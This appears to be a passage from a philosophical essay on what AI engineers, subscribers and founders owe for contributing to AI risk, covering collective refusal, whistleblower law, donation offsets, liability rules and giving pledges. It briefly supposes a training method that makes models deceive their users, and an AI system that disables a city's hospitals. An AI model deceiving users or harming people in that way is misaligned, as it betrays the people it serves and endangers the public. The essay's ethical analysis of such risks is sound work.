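Engineers who could delay a model only by acting together have a reason to find one another, and may have a duty to. Virginia Held argued for something similar in 1970. She imagined strangers who could save a man trapped in a collapsed building only by acting together, but who could not agree on how to do it. Held thought they could be responsible for failing to form a group that could decide. More recently, Stephanie Collins has argued that people who can't prevent a harm separately can each have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could.

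If they are right, an engineer who has never asked her colleagues what they would do can't excuse herself by saying that her own refusal would change nothing. Asking takes little effort. Turner found many of his signatories by noticing who had reacted to a message.

The duty has limits. A group may fail to form however hard she tries, and she need not spend every evening on a campaign that nobody joins. Some people are much better placed to organise than others, however much they contribute to the risk. A recruiter who knows half the research staff, for example, might achieve more than most engineers.

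Turner himself was sceptical of large coalitions. He thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers quit, because AI companies depend on a few stars, and that ten hard-to-replace people, or even one, might be enough. He also worried that managers could break up a group by offering its senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. If ten star researchers threaten to leave, and the threat works only if at least eight stand firm, the company has to win over three. At Turner's figure, that would cost $45 million, a small sum for a company that hopes investors will value it at more than $1 trillion.

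A conditional promise would remove one of these weaknesses. If each researcher agrees to refuse a type of work only once 50 others have agreed too, none of them risks acting alone. The company could still buy some of them off afterwards, but a researcher who had promised publicly would find it more embarrassing to accept.

Someone too junior to start such an effort may still have to join one. She has a much weaker excuse for staying out once others have organised it and she can add her name at little risk.

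### How legal protection changes the duty

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mostly cover people who report illegal activity, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement.

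The signatories wanted companies to drop such agreements where they cover risks, set up anonymous reporting, and let staff criticise their employer openly. According to AI for Less Suffering, they also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. So they accepted the usual order of steps, as long as employees could go public as a last step.

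Governments have since written some of this into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that train the most powerful models when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but not to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

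In the European Union, the whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. It protects current and former employees, contractors and shareholders. If an employer punishes someone who has made a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. This helps because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and her co-authors describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may keep quiet in case she is.

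The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses by then, so Grassley, a Republican, will no longer chair the committee responsible for the bill.

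Congress could also weaken existing protection. A proposal before the House would, for three years, replace state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to one sponsor's office, these laws include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Whether California's whistleblower rules would survive depends on the final wording.

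These laws matter morally because they change how much a person can expect to lose by speaking up. Suppose an evaluator would lose $900,000 if her company dismissed her for reporting a danger, and without legal protection the chance of dismissal is 40%. Her expected loss from reporting is $360,000. Now suppose a new law cuts that chance to 10% and would let her recover $600,000 in court if she were dismissed. She would then lose $300,000 if dismissed, so her expected loss falls to $30,000. If someone in her position must accept an expected loss of up to $100,000 to report a danger this serious, the law gives her a duty to report that she did not have before.

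De George's account gives a similar result, since he asks whether the chance of success is worth the risk to her, and a regulator that must investigate her report also improves that chance. For Davis, her duty came from her part in the wrong and existed before the law, but the law has removed an excuse for not fulfilling it.

Whistleblower protection does not always cover the people who contribute most to the danger. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes many safety staff but few pretraining researchers or recruiters. The others can still use California's general whistleblower law if they think their employer is breaking the law. If they report dangerous but legal conduct, they take a greater risk than a safety evaluator does. If greater personal risk weakens the duty to speak, the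 evaluator has the stronger duty, even though the pretraining researcher adds more to the danger.

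## Offsetting one's contribution through safety work or donations

A subscriber has no job to leave, no tasks to refuse and no inside knowledge to report. She can cancel her subscription, but she may find the chatbot very useful and doubt that losing her $20 a month would affect the company. Offsetting may appeal to her, since she could keep the chatbot and give money to AI safety work.

Jeffrey Ladish (2023) described an early example of offsetting in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*. He expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years, so he decided to give $240 to GovAI, which works on AI regulation, and $240 to MIRI, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He thought OpenAI was reckless, but also that people who worry about AI would put themselves at a disadvantage by refusing to use it. He hoped a public offset would show others that he took the harm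 seriously. Asked why he had matched his spending dollar for dollar, he said he had no principled reason, except that equal amounts are an obvious point for people to settle on.

### The price of offsetting a subscription

In October 2025 Michael Dickens, a Claude subscriber who gives a lot to AI safety, tried to work out the right amount. His model follows one dollar of subscription money through four steps:

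1. The dollar adds to the company's revenue, which raises the value investors put on the company. Dickens's middle estimate is that it adds $7, a typical multiple for startups, though investors had recently valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue.
2. A higher valuation lets the company raise and spend more money. Dickens thinks companies raise 5% to 20% of their valuation. At 10%, the company spends an extra 70 cents.
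3. He expects AI companies to spend $66 billion in 2026, and divides the extra spending by that total.
4. He multiplies the resulting fraction by the cost of cancelling all the harm these companies do. He assumes that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, which puts the cost somewhere between $300 million and $10 billion.

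If cancelling all the harm costs $2 billion, a donation of about 2 cents offsets the extra 70 cents of spending ($0.70 × $2 billion ÷ $66 billion). Dickens's model allows for a wide range of values and gives a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents per dollar of subscription. At the mean, a $20 monthly subscription requires a donation of about $17 a month. He uses the mean because a small chance of doing a lot of harm adds to the expected harm.

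But the mean depends on the values Dickens knows least about. Using the highest figure he mentions for each uncertain input (a multiple of 36, 20% and $10 billion) gives only $1.09, so a mean as high as 87 cents must come partly from a small chance of values more extreme than any he mentions.

The result depends most on the revenue multiple, which he thinks could be anything from almost nothing to about 36, and on the cost of cancelling all the harm, which he calls the hardest to estimate. The $66 billion matters less. The assumptions he lists seem to imply $84 billion, but using that figure would lower the result by only about a fifth.

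A comment in *Jacob Watts's Quick takes* suggests a much smaller offset of $10 a year for a $20 monthly subscription. The commenter hadn't calculated this figure, but proposed doing so by assuming that a 1% increase in safety spending cancels a 1% increase in capabilities spending. In Dickens's model, this assumption would lower the cost of cancelling all the harm to what people already spend on safety. If that is $66 million and the other inputs stay the same, the donation for a $240 annual subscription falls from about $5 to 17 cents.

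The estimated offset could also be higher. Another commenter told Ladish that safety research lacks ideas and skilled people more than money. If so, it might take $200 billion to cancel the harm, and the subscriber would owe about $500 a year, more than twice what she pays for the chatbot. If no amount of money could make AI safe, she could not offset her subscription by donating. Dickens assumes that money alone could solve the problem only to make the calculation possible, and admits that the assumption is false.

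Dickens's model also assumes that each dollar has the average effect. If reliable buffers like the ones Budolfson describes absorb the effect of a single subscription, the expected harm is much smaller. Dickens settled on donating a dollar for every dollar he spends on Claude, because it is a round number and the model isn't precise. Ladish chose the same ratio without a model.

Neel Nanda thought that calculations like these cause more stress than they are worth. He told Ladish's readers that one subscription does very little harm compared with the good someone like Ladish does through his work. That may be true, but a typical subscriber doesn't work on AI safety. A commenter on *Cancelling GPT subscription* suggested a simpler test for her. If the chatbot isn't worth the combined price of the subscription and the offset, perhaps it isn't worth the harm either. On Dickens's mean estimate,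 that price is $37 a month.

### Can an offset make a contribution permissible?

Even if the subscriber knew the right amount, paying it might not justify her subscription. The best argument that it would comes from the ethics of climate change. The philosopher John Broome argues that we have a duty of justice not to harm others by emitting greenhouse gases, and that we can fulfil it by offsetting everything we emit. He says our emissions harm nobody if we add nothing to the atmosphere overall. In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Orri Stefánsson cites an estimate that an average American could offset a lifetime of emissions for $6,000, or about 20 cents a day.

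*Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (Barry and Cullity 2021) defends some offsets in terms of risk. In one example, a man's motorboat releases a toxin that will cause one expected death from cancer in a town downstream. While he is out, he runs a machine that extracts the same amount of toxin from the river. Nobody in the town is in more danger than if he had stayed at home, so his trip seems permissible.

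They don't accept every way of balancing the risk. If the town has already paid him to run the extractor, he can't count that work as an offset for his boat trip, because he owes it to the town. Nor can he pay his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip and then take his own boat out, since that would only replace Ned's pollution with his own. On their view, a person can offset her pollution by removing pollution, but not by paying others to pollute less.

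In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Brian Berkey says this is too strict. Suppose it costs $100 to extract as much toxin as one trip releases, and Ned will stay at home if paid $50. If the boater pays Ned $50 and spends another $50 on extraction, the river ends up cleaner than if he spends the whole $100 on extraction. It would be strange if only the option that is worse for the town were permissible. Berkey would let boaters pay others to stay at home, as long as they spend at least what it would cost to remove their own pollution. If there were no extractor, though, all the boaters would have to stay at home.

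For a subscriber, funding a campaign to slow AI companies down is like paying Ned. Funding safety research is more like running the extractor, because it removes some of the danger from the models that companies build anyway. But nobody can measure how much danger a research grant removes, or be sure it removes any. If safety research doesn't work, then on Berkey's view the subscriber can't make her subscription permissible, however much she gives to campaigns.

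Berkey also argues that carbon offsets are cheap largely because so few people buy them. He thinks that most people wrongly fail to offset and that those who do offset should not profit from this failure, so they ought to pay what an offset would cost if everyone bought one. Dickens's method comes close to this because it divides up the cost of cancelling all the harm. Matching percentages gives a much lower price only because people now spend so little on safety.

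### The arsonist and the storm

Other cases make offsetting look much worse. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson imagine a man who loves arson and burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then pays for fire safety in poor countries, which prevents at least six similar deaths but does not make the arson permissible.

They argue that carbon offsetting works similarly. The weather is so sensitive to small changes that emitting gas in one place and removing it in another will alter which storms and droughts occur for decades. As a result, some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and others will be saved.

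Stefánsson makes the same point against Broome. If a traveller's flight causes a storm that kills one person, and the trees he plants prevent a drought that would have killed someone else, he has done nothing for the person killed in the storm. He owed her a duty not to harm her, and he can't fulfil it by helping a stranger. Stefánsson concludes that the traveller has more reason to give the money to a malaria charity than to buy offsets. For the $6,000 that would offset a lifetime of emissions, such a charity can save one or two children, while the offset saves at most seven years of life in total, spread over billions of people.

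Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply with a lottery example. Someone will draw a ball from a bag to decide which of 100 people suffers a harm, and you shake the bag first. You will probably change who suffers, but you have not raised anyone's chance of being harmed, so you have imposed no risk. They think that enough offsetting, at the right times, is like shaking the bag, because nobody can tell in advance who will gain or lose, and they hold that recklessness depends on the evidence a person has when she acts.

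John and colleagues respond with the case of a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians. Before they land, she regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, where someone will put it on, though she doesn't know who. The vest lowers each civilian's risk by as much as the bullets raised it, but she has still acted wrongly. If so, leaving everyone's risk unchanged isn't always enough.

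They also argue that it is hard to allow some offsets without allowing all of them. If a person can offset a minor wrong, she can presumably offset a slightly worse one by doing a little more good, and so on until the arsonist can offset his fire. To avoid this, we must either reject all offsets that help people other than the victims or draw a sharp line between two wrongs that hardly differ.

In an earlier blog post, *Can we offset immorality?*, Askell concluded that people may offset only trivial wrongs, if any. Scott Alexander, in *Axiology, Morality, Law*, agreed that people can offset carbon emissions but not the destruction of a city. One could defend this distinction by saying that its boundary is vague, like the one between a hill and a mountain. A single subscription is probably minor enough to offset, but a career spent making dangerous models more powerful may not be.

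### A danger that everyone shares

Stefánsson's objection depends on the offset helping different people from those the emissions harm, as when one person is exposed to a storm and another escapes a drought. Human extinction would kill everyone, so this difference largely disappears. If a subscription raises the chance of extinction by one in a trillion and a donation lowers it by the same amount, the donation protects the same people the subscription endangers. This holds for outcomes as well as risks, because if the subscription did lead to extinction, its victims would include everyone the donation might have saved.

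Stefánsson allows for rare exceptions of this sort. If your neighbour is about to take the same drive in a similar car and you pay him to stay at home, you may prevent the same harm that you would otherwise cause. The mercenary's case is also less relevant to extinction. Her bullets may kill one civilian while her vest saves another, but extinction would not spare some people at the expense of others.

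The objection still applies to smaller disasters. If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the patients there are worse off even if the subscriber's donation prevents an attack on a different hospital. She would then be like someone who pollutes one river and cleans another, which Barry and Cullity agree is hard to justify.

Timing is a bigger problem for offsetting AI risk than for offsetting carbon. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) argues that delay in offsetting can increase the risk. Barry and Cullity accept that most offsets take effect after the emissions, but calculate that a delay of a year leaves only about a thousandth of the expected harm, because the gas would otherwise stay in the atmosphere for over 1,000 years. People who fear AI often expect a catastrophe much sooner than that. Suppose someone's subscription adds equally to the danger in each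 of the next ten years, and the safety research she funds to offset it takes five years to have any effect. The research protects nobody from a catastrophe in the first five years, and to offset her total contribution it has to lower the yearly risk in the last five by twice as much as her subscription raises it.

A subscriber could also cancel and donate anyway, which would leave everyone safer still. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) similarly concludes that we should offset our emissions but that avoiding them is better. Askell replies in her blog post that an offset is, by definition, something a person would not have done otherwise, so we should compare the options that person would really take.

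This reply helps only people whose offsets add to what they already give. Dickens had given to AI safety before but never as an offset, so he planned to give an extra $240 a year. If he had relabelled part of his usual donations, he would have offset nothing.

Stefánsson's advice to give to the most effective charity is also less of a challenge here. Someone who believes AI might kill everyone may already think safety work does more good than malaria nets. If she doesn't, she has to decide whether to protect the people she endangers or to help others more. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that we have a stronger reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity, even if offsetting fulfils only some of our duties to particular people. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction would fulfil at least some of the subscriber's duties to everyone she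 puts at risk.

### Capabilities researchers who do safety work

Many AI staff would prefer to offset their contribution through their work. John and colleagues distinguish between preventing the harm one would have done and counterbalancing it with a separate good. A man who drops a brick over a woman's foot and catches it in time has prevented the harm. If the brick breaks her foot and he gives money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, he has only counterbalanced it.

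A capabilities researcher can sometimes undo part of her contribution. Suppose she devised a training method that makes models more likely to deceive their users. If she finds the fault before anyone else adopts the method and persuades her company to abandon it, she has undone that part of her contribution. Once other companies have copied the method, she can no longer undo her contribution, but she can counterbalance it by studying how to detect deception in models.

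Undoing a contribution to AI risk is morally better than offsetting it because it leaves less to justify. To the extent that a contributor undoes the danger she created, the people at risk no longer have to rely on her research to protect them from it. A remedial duty therefore seems to require her to undo what she can first and then offset the rest.

Counterbalancing could take a long time. The engineer whose capabilities work added 8 expected deaths could prevent 4 in a safety job of the same length, so she would owe six years of safety work for three years of capabilities work. Everyone would face more danger in the meantime.

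An engineer who does safety work alongside her capabilities work avoids most of the delay. At the same rates, she needs two days of safety work for every day of capabilities work, so she can spend at most a third of her time on capabilities. Few employers would agree to that. She also can't use safety work she already owes for past capabilities work to justify what she does now, just as the boater can't use the extraction he already owes the town to justify a new trip.

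On Barry and Cullity's view, she must offset all 8 expected deaths, even though a replacement would have done nine-tenths of her capabilities work. She might claim that she has only 0.8 to offset, but on their view this is like taking credit for keeping Ned off the river, because she kept another engineer from adding to the danger only by adding to it herself.

Replaceability does reduce the credit she gets for safety work. If another researcher would have done nine-tenths of it, her work prevents 0.4 expected deaths instead of 4, and she would need twenty such jobs to offset her earlier one. People gain very little from her work if a colleague would have protected them almost as well, so it may be fair to count only a tenth of the good even though the harm counts in full. She would do better to look for safety work that nobody else is likely to do.

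On Kutz's view, even a perfect offset would not end a contributor's complicity, because she would still be doing her part in the company's project. Carlsmith expected his work at Anthropic to reduce the danger itself, so he didn't defend joining as an offset.

### Safety work that adds to the danger

Critics point out that safety work can help a company sell its models, and an offset fails if it does as much harm as good. Suppose a safety project prevents 4 expected deaths by making models more obedient but adds 3 by helping the company grow. The project then offsets only 1 expected death. If it adds 5 instead, the engineer has more to offset than before.

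This objection is most serious for safety work inside the companies. It applies less to outside groups that test models or study regulation, and least to campaigns for a slowdown. Dickens suspects that 100 times as much spending on technical research alone would not cancel the companies' harm, and that some of the money should go to policy and advocacy.

The donations least likely to speed up AI work are those that get others to do less of it, but on Barry and Cullity's view such donations can't justify the donor's own contribution. Berkey's view handles this better. It lets an AI subscriber fund campaigns to reduce others' AI work if they protect people best, as long as she spends at least what it would cost to remove the danger she adds.

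A commenter in Watts's thread proposed that companies sell an offset along with their chatbots, through a checkbox that would reserve a customer's payments for safety research. The commenter expected this to create new problems. One predictable problem is that a company already spending $100 million on safety could receive $10 million through the checkbox, cut its own contribution to $90 million, and spend the difference on larger models. The checkbox would offset something only if the company promised to add the money to its existing safety budget and outsiders could verify that it did.

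Watts preferred to pay an independent safety organisation to run an openly available model for him, so that none of his subscription would go to a leading AI company. If the model were good enough, a subscriber who did this would have little to offset.

### Why the offset doesn't depend on the number of contributors

One simple way to set a contributor's offset is to divide the total cost equally. If cancelling the harm of AI development costs $2 billion a year and 5,000 people contribute to that development, each share is $400,000, which is the whole salary of the engineer who was deciding whether to resign. Each share would be $60,000 at the lower end of Dickens's range and $2 million at the upper end.

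Dividing the total offset equally among contributors gives the right amounts only if everyone adds the same harm. A researcher whose ideas add 80 expected deaths needs ten times the offset of an engineer who adds 8, even if both count as one contributor in 5,000. If she offsets only an equal share, most of the danger she adds remains, and the people at risk have no reason to care that she offset as much as her colleagues did.

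The amount also should not shrink just because more people subscribe. Suppose the number of subscribers doubles, and the companies' spending and the danger they create double with it. Each subscriber's share of the total halves, but her $20 still pays for as much computing power and adds as much danger, so she needs to donate as much as before. Dickens's model gives the same result if the cost of cancelling all the harm also doubles, because half the share of twice the cost is the same amount.

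An offset therefore has to prevent as much expected harm as a person adds, and she may not be able to afford that. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year but would have to donate $2 million a year to cancel the danger she creates. Donating all she can would cancel only part of that danger, so she could not rely on offsetting to justify keeping her job.

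## Compensating the people put at risk

An engineer who can't afford to offset the risk she adds may owe compensation to the people she leaves exposed to it. People usually compensate others after harming them, but any compensation for extinction has to come beforehand.

### Paying in advance

The prospect of a lawsuit can't deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Investors have no reason to worry about one either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi remarks that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares will do no better or worse than its bonds.

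We can roughly estimate how large an advance payment would have to be. Regulators in the United States value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, based largely on how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. At $10 million per death, the payment for a one-in-a-million chance of dying would be $10. Paying that to each of 8 billion people would cost $80 billion. Anthropic alone could afford that, since it had $112.4 billion in cash in June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. But if 5,000 contributors split the bill equally, each would owe $16 million.

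If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, everyone should get $10,000, for a total of $80 trillion, or about two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. At 10%, the total is $8 quadrillion, or roughly 70 years of world output. These figures may be too low, because people want more money per unit of risk as the risk grows, and few would sell their lives at any price. So contributors could pay in advance only for a very small danger. If the danger is as large as Hubinger believes, they can't compensate people for it and can only try to reduce it.

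Paying someone is also different from getting her permission. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why we shouldn't let people violate others' rights as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers was that the violator would keep all the gains from the exchange, whereas someone who needs permission must offer a price the other person accepts. A parent who would have refused $1 million to let a company endanger her child still has a complaint if the company does it anyway and pays her the money.

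### Can a risk wrong someone it never injures?

If the catastrophe never happens, it is unclear whether contributors owe anything for having risked it. Imagine a man aims at a sleeping stranger with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that exposing someone to a risk does not in itself harm her. A stranger whom a bullet misses is as healthy as before, so she has no loss to compensate. If exposure were a harm, a stranger whom the bullet hit would have suffered two harms, the risk and the wound, and it seems odd to pay her for both. American courts mostly agree with Perry. Someone who has inhaled a toxic chemical usually can't recover damages until she falls ill, though some courts make the polluter pay for medical checks in the meantime.

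Claire Finkelstein, another legal philosopher, argues that exposure to risk is a harm because it makes a person's prospects worse. If a thief steals a lottery ticket, its owner has lost something even if the ticket would not have won. But the owner could have sold the ticket before the draw, while the sleeping stranger had nothing to sell. John Oberdiek argues instead that imposing a risk takes away safe options. Someone who hides traps on several paths through a wood has restricted where a walker can safely go, even if the walker takes a path without a trap. The risk of extinction from AI leaves people no safe option, because they cannot avoid it by moving elsewhere.

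The man with the revolver clearly wronged the stranger, but that doesn't mean he owes her money. He may owe her an explanation and an apology instead. If a friend had paid him $1,000 to pull the trigger, it would seem wrong for him to keep the money, even though the stranger lost nothing.

A risk can also burden people before anything goes wrong. Governments pay to test AI models, hospitals pay for protection against cyberattacks, and a couple who expect a catastrophe within ten years may decide not to have children. Contributors could compensate people for some of these burdens without settling whether risk itself is a harm, just as a polluter can pay for medical checks.

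A pretraining researcher can't excuse herself by objecting that we all endanger one another without paying compensation, because a farmer who has never used a computer does nothing comparable to endanger her. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that drivers impose roughly equal risks on each other, and that an injured person has a claim to compensation when the risk was greater than any she imposed in return. He was writing about injuries, but his reasoning also explains why drivers owe each other nothing for mere exposure to risk.

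### After a disaster with survivors

Most disasters that AI might cause would leave survivors. If an AI system disables a city's hospitals, contributors can compensate the patients in the ordinary way.

After such a disaster, courts could also charge for a worse one that didn't happen. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes punitive damages for accidents that reveal a danger too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a fault causes $10 million of damage but had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per death, the expected harm from that risk is $1 billion, which the court could add to the damages. This would partly solve the problem of deterrence, but the people injured in the small accident would collect money for a risk that a million others also faced. It would be fairer to spend most of that money on protecting everyone.

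Once a court has set the total, it has to divide that sum among the wrongdoers. Suppose two companies and a freelance programmer write an AI agent together, and each sells copies to hospitals under their own name. None of them runs the safety tests they should. One copy goes wrong and injures patients, who are entitled to $100 million. The larger company wrote 60% of the program and sold 70% of the copies. The smaller company wrote 39% and sold 28%. The freelancer, who has $3 million, wrote 1% and sold 2%.

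Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer pays only for its part in causing the harm. If the court measures that part by how much of the program each wrote, the companies pay $60 million and $39 million, and the freelancer pays $1 million.

Joint and several liability lets the patients collect the full $100 million from any one of the three, who can then recover the excess from the other two. If all three can pay, each ends up paying the same amount as under proportionate liability.

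Market-share liability applies when nobody can tell whose product did the damage. The companies pay $70 million and $28 million, and the freelancer pays $2 million.

The rules differ most when both companies are bankrupt and have nothing left:

| Rule | Freelancer pays if everyone can pay | Freelancer pays if both companies are bankrupt | Patients receive if both companies are bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
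| Proportionate | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Joint and several | $1 million | $3 million (all she has) | $3 million |
| Market share | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

Joint and several liability can protect innocent people from losing out when one wrongdoer can't pay. In this case it ruins the freelancer and still leaves the patients with only 3% of what they should get. It does more good when there are many small contributors. If 50 freelancers had each written 1% of the program, and each had $3 million, they could pay the whole bill at $2 million each. Each would pay twice her own share, so this is another way of taking up slack.

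The extra payment can be compared to a case in which a careful driver loses control of her car and a pedestrian can save himself only by killing her. Tadros thinks she is liable to some harm but not to death, and that any further harm could be justified only as the lesser evil. Similarly, a court could take $1 million from the original freelancer because she owes it, and her other $2 million because it would be worse to leave the patients with even less. She would then have a claim to recover the $2 million from the companies. Joint and several liability gives her that claim, but it is worthless if they are bankrupt.

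Some American states compromise by holding a defendant liable for the whole sum only if she bears more than half of the fault. Under that rule a small contributor never has to pay anyone else's share.

### Sindell and the missing manufacturer

Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers said DES had given them cancer years after their mothers took it, but they could not identify the companies that had made their mothers' pills. Justice Mosk, writing for four of the seven judges on California's Supreme Court, allowed them to sue manufacturers that together had made a substantial share of the drug. Each manufacturer would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could show that it had not made their mothers' pills.

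Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, objected that the women could collect large sums without proving that any of the companies had probably caused their cancer. He thought the rule guaranteed that the women would win on causation, because the companies couldn't disprove it any more than the women could prove it. The freelancer could make the same complaint, since there is a 98% chance that she did not sell the faulty copy.

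But if there are many accidents, she pays about as much as she should. Suppose there are 50, each causing $100 million of harm. Because she sold 2% of the copies, we would expect one of the 50 faulty copies to be hers. She owes $2 million for each accident, or $100 million in total, which is the cost of the one she probably caused.

Later decisions limited the rule in favour of small contributors. In 1985 Mosk held that a manufacturer with 10% of national sales did not have a substantial share, so the rule would not help the patients if the two companies had disappeared and only the freelancer was left to sue. In 1988 he held that each manufacturer owes only its own percentage, so the victims do not receive the missing manufacturers' shares.

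The rule suits AI companies less well than it suited the makers of DES. The pills were alike, so a company that sold twice as many caused about twice as much harm. AI models vary, and a careless company with 5% of the customers might create most of the danger. The rule also doesn't fit individual engineers or recruiters, because they have no market share.

### Should employees pay when the company is the defendant?

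Victims of an AI disaster would normally sue the company, because employers are liable for what their staff do at work. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Employees can still be personally liable for their own negligence, but they rarely pay. In a 1957 English case, a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers compensated the father, then recovered the money from the son. After strong criticism, insurers agreed not to make such claims unless the employee had acted in bad faith. California requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer by doing their jobs, even if the employer's instructions were unlawful, unless the employee believed that they were.

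There are good reasons for the company to pay first. It decides what to build, keeps most of the revenue and can buy insurance. An engineer who feared having to pay personally might also hide a fault she would otherwise have reported.

When a company pays damages, its employees lose very little. If a company worth $1.5 trillion pays $3 billion and its value falls by that amount, or 0.2%, an engineer with $600,000 in shares loses $1,200. That may be roughly fair for one of thousands of contributors.

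If the company goes bankrupt, the argument for leaving employees alone is much weaker. Suppose the engineer sells her shares a month before the disaster. The buyer loses the whole investment, and the company has too little left to pay the victims, but she keeps $600,000 that she earned from the work that injured them. A court might have no power to take any of it, but she should probably give some of it to the victims.

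Anthropic's legal form doesn't give people at risk a right to payment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct" and its stated public benefit. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty.

### Giving up what the work has earned

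The engineer who sold her shares in time may have a duty to give up the money even if she caused only a tiny fraction of the danger. The political theorist Daniel Butt argues that even a person who innocently benefits from an injustice can owe something to its victims. He thinks someone who sincerely condemns the injustice can't be content to keep what she gained from it while the victims still suffer. This duty never requires her to give up more than she gained.

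Robert Goodin and Christian Barry consider people who benefit from a wrong they took no part in. Someone who inherits a stolen painting, for example, should return it to its owner. If she can't return a benefit to the person with the best claim to it, she may still have a duty not to keep it.

These arguments apply most directly to innocent shareholders such as pension savers. An engineer who knows about the danger has a weaker claim to her gains, because she contributed to the wrong as well as benefiting from it. The law often makes wrongdoers give up their profits even when the victim has lost nothing. In a 1946 Washington case, a company used a man's stored egg-washing machine without his permission. He had not been using it, but the court still made the company pay him the labour costs it had saved. If the threat from AI passes without injuring anyone, contributors' pay is like the company's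 savings.

The engineer's gain is what she earned above what she would have made elsewhere. If she stays for two years, her gain is $900,000 before tax, the same amount she would have lost by leaving at the start. Giving it up would leave her no poorer than if she had left, so the $500,000 limit on what she must bear is a weak defence for keeping it. She might fairly ask to give up less if she has already spent the money on her children, or if she reasonably believed at the time that the work was permissible.

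This sum doesn't depend on her causal share. A recruiter who gained the same amount from the project would have to give up the same amount, even if she contributed only a tenth as much to the threat. A student who had an important idea during a badly paid internship might have almost nothing to give up, though he might still owe compensation.

Critics of this approach ask why the source of someone's wealth should matter so much. If two pension savers are equally rich and equally innocent, it seems arbitrary to ask more of the one whose fund happened to buy AI shares. This is a good objection to asking more of pension savers, but it hardly applies to staff who chose the work knowing the danger.

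Another difficulty is that the engineer's money came from investors and customers, not from the people she endangered. Some of it may not have come from the wrong at all. Suppose her shares are worth $600,000 but would have been worth $400,000 if the company had developed its models safely. Then only $200,000 of her gain comes from taking wrongful risks. Nobody can measure this precisely, but someone who believes that no company can yet build such systems safely can't easily claim that much of her gain was innocent.

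Returning the money to everyone at risk is impractical, because $900,000 divided among 8 billion people is about a hundredth of a cent each. She could instead spend it on something that protects all of them. This spending might also offset the danger she added, though the amount she spent would depend on what she gained rather than on the size of that danger.

### What Anthropic's staff have pledged

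Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Fortune (2026) had reported in January that all seven co-founders were pledging to give away 80% of their wealth. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the pledged amount at $112 billion. If they keep the pledge, they will still have about $28 billion between them, an average of $4 billion each.

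The Anthropic founders' giving pledges are not legally binding. According to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026), the company's prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open.

About half of the company's 5,300 employees take part in a separate donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every share from newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion. If the pledges all come from current staff, they average almost $9 million per participant. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so these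 figures depend on the share price then and on whether employees honour their pledges.

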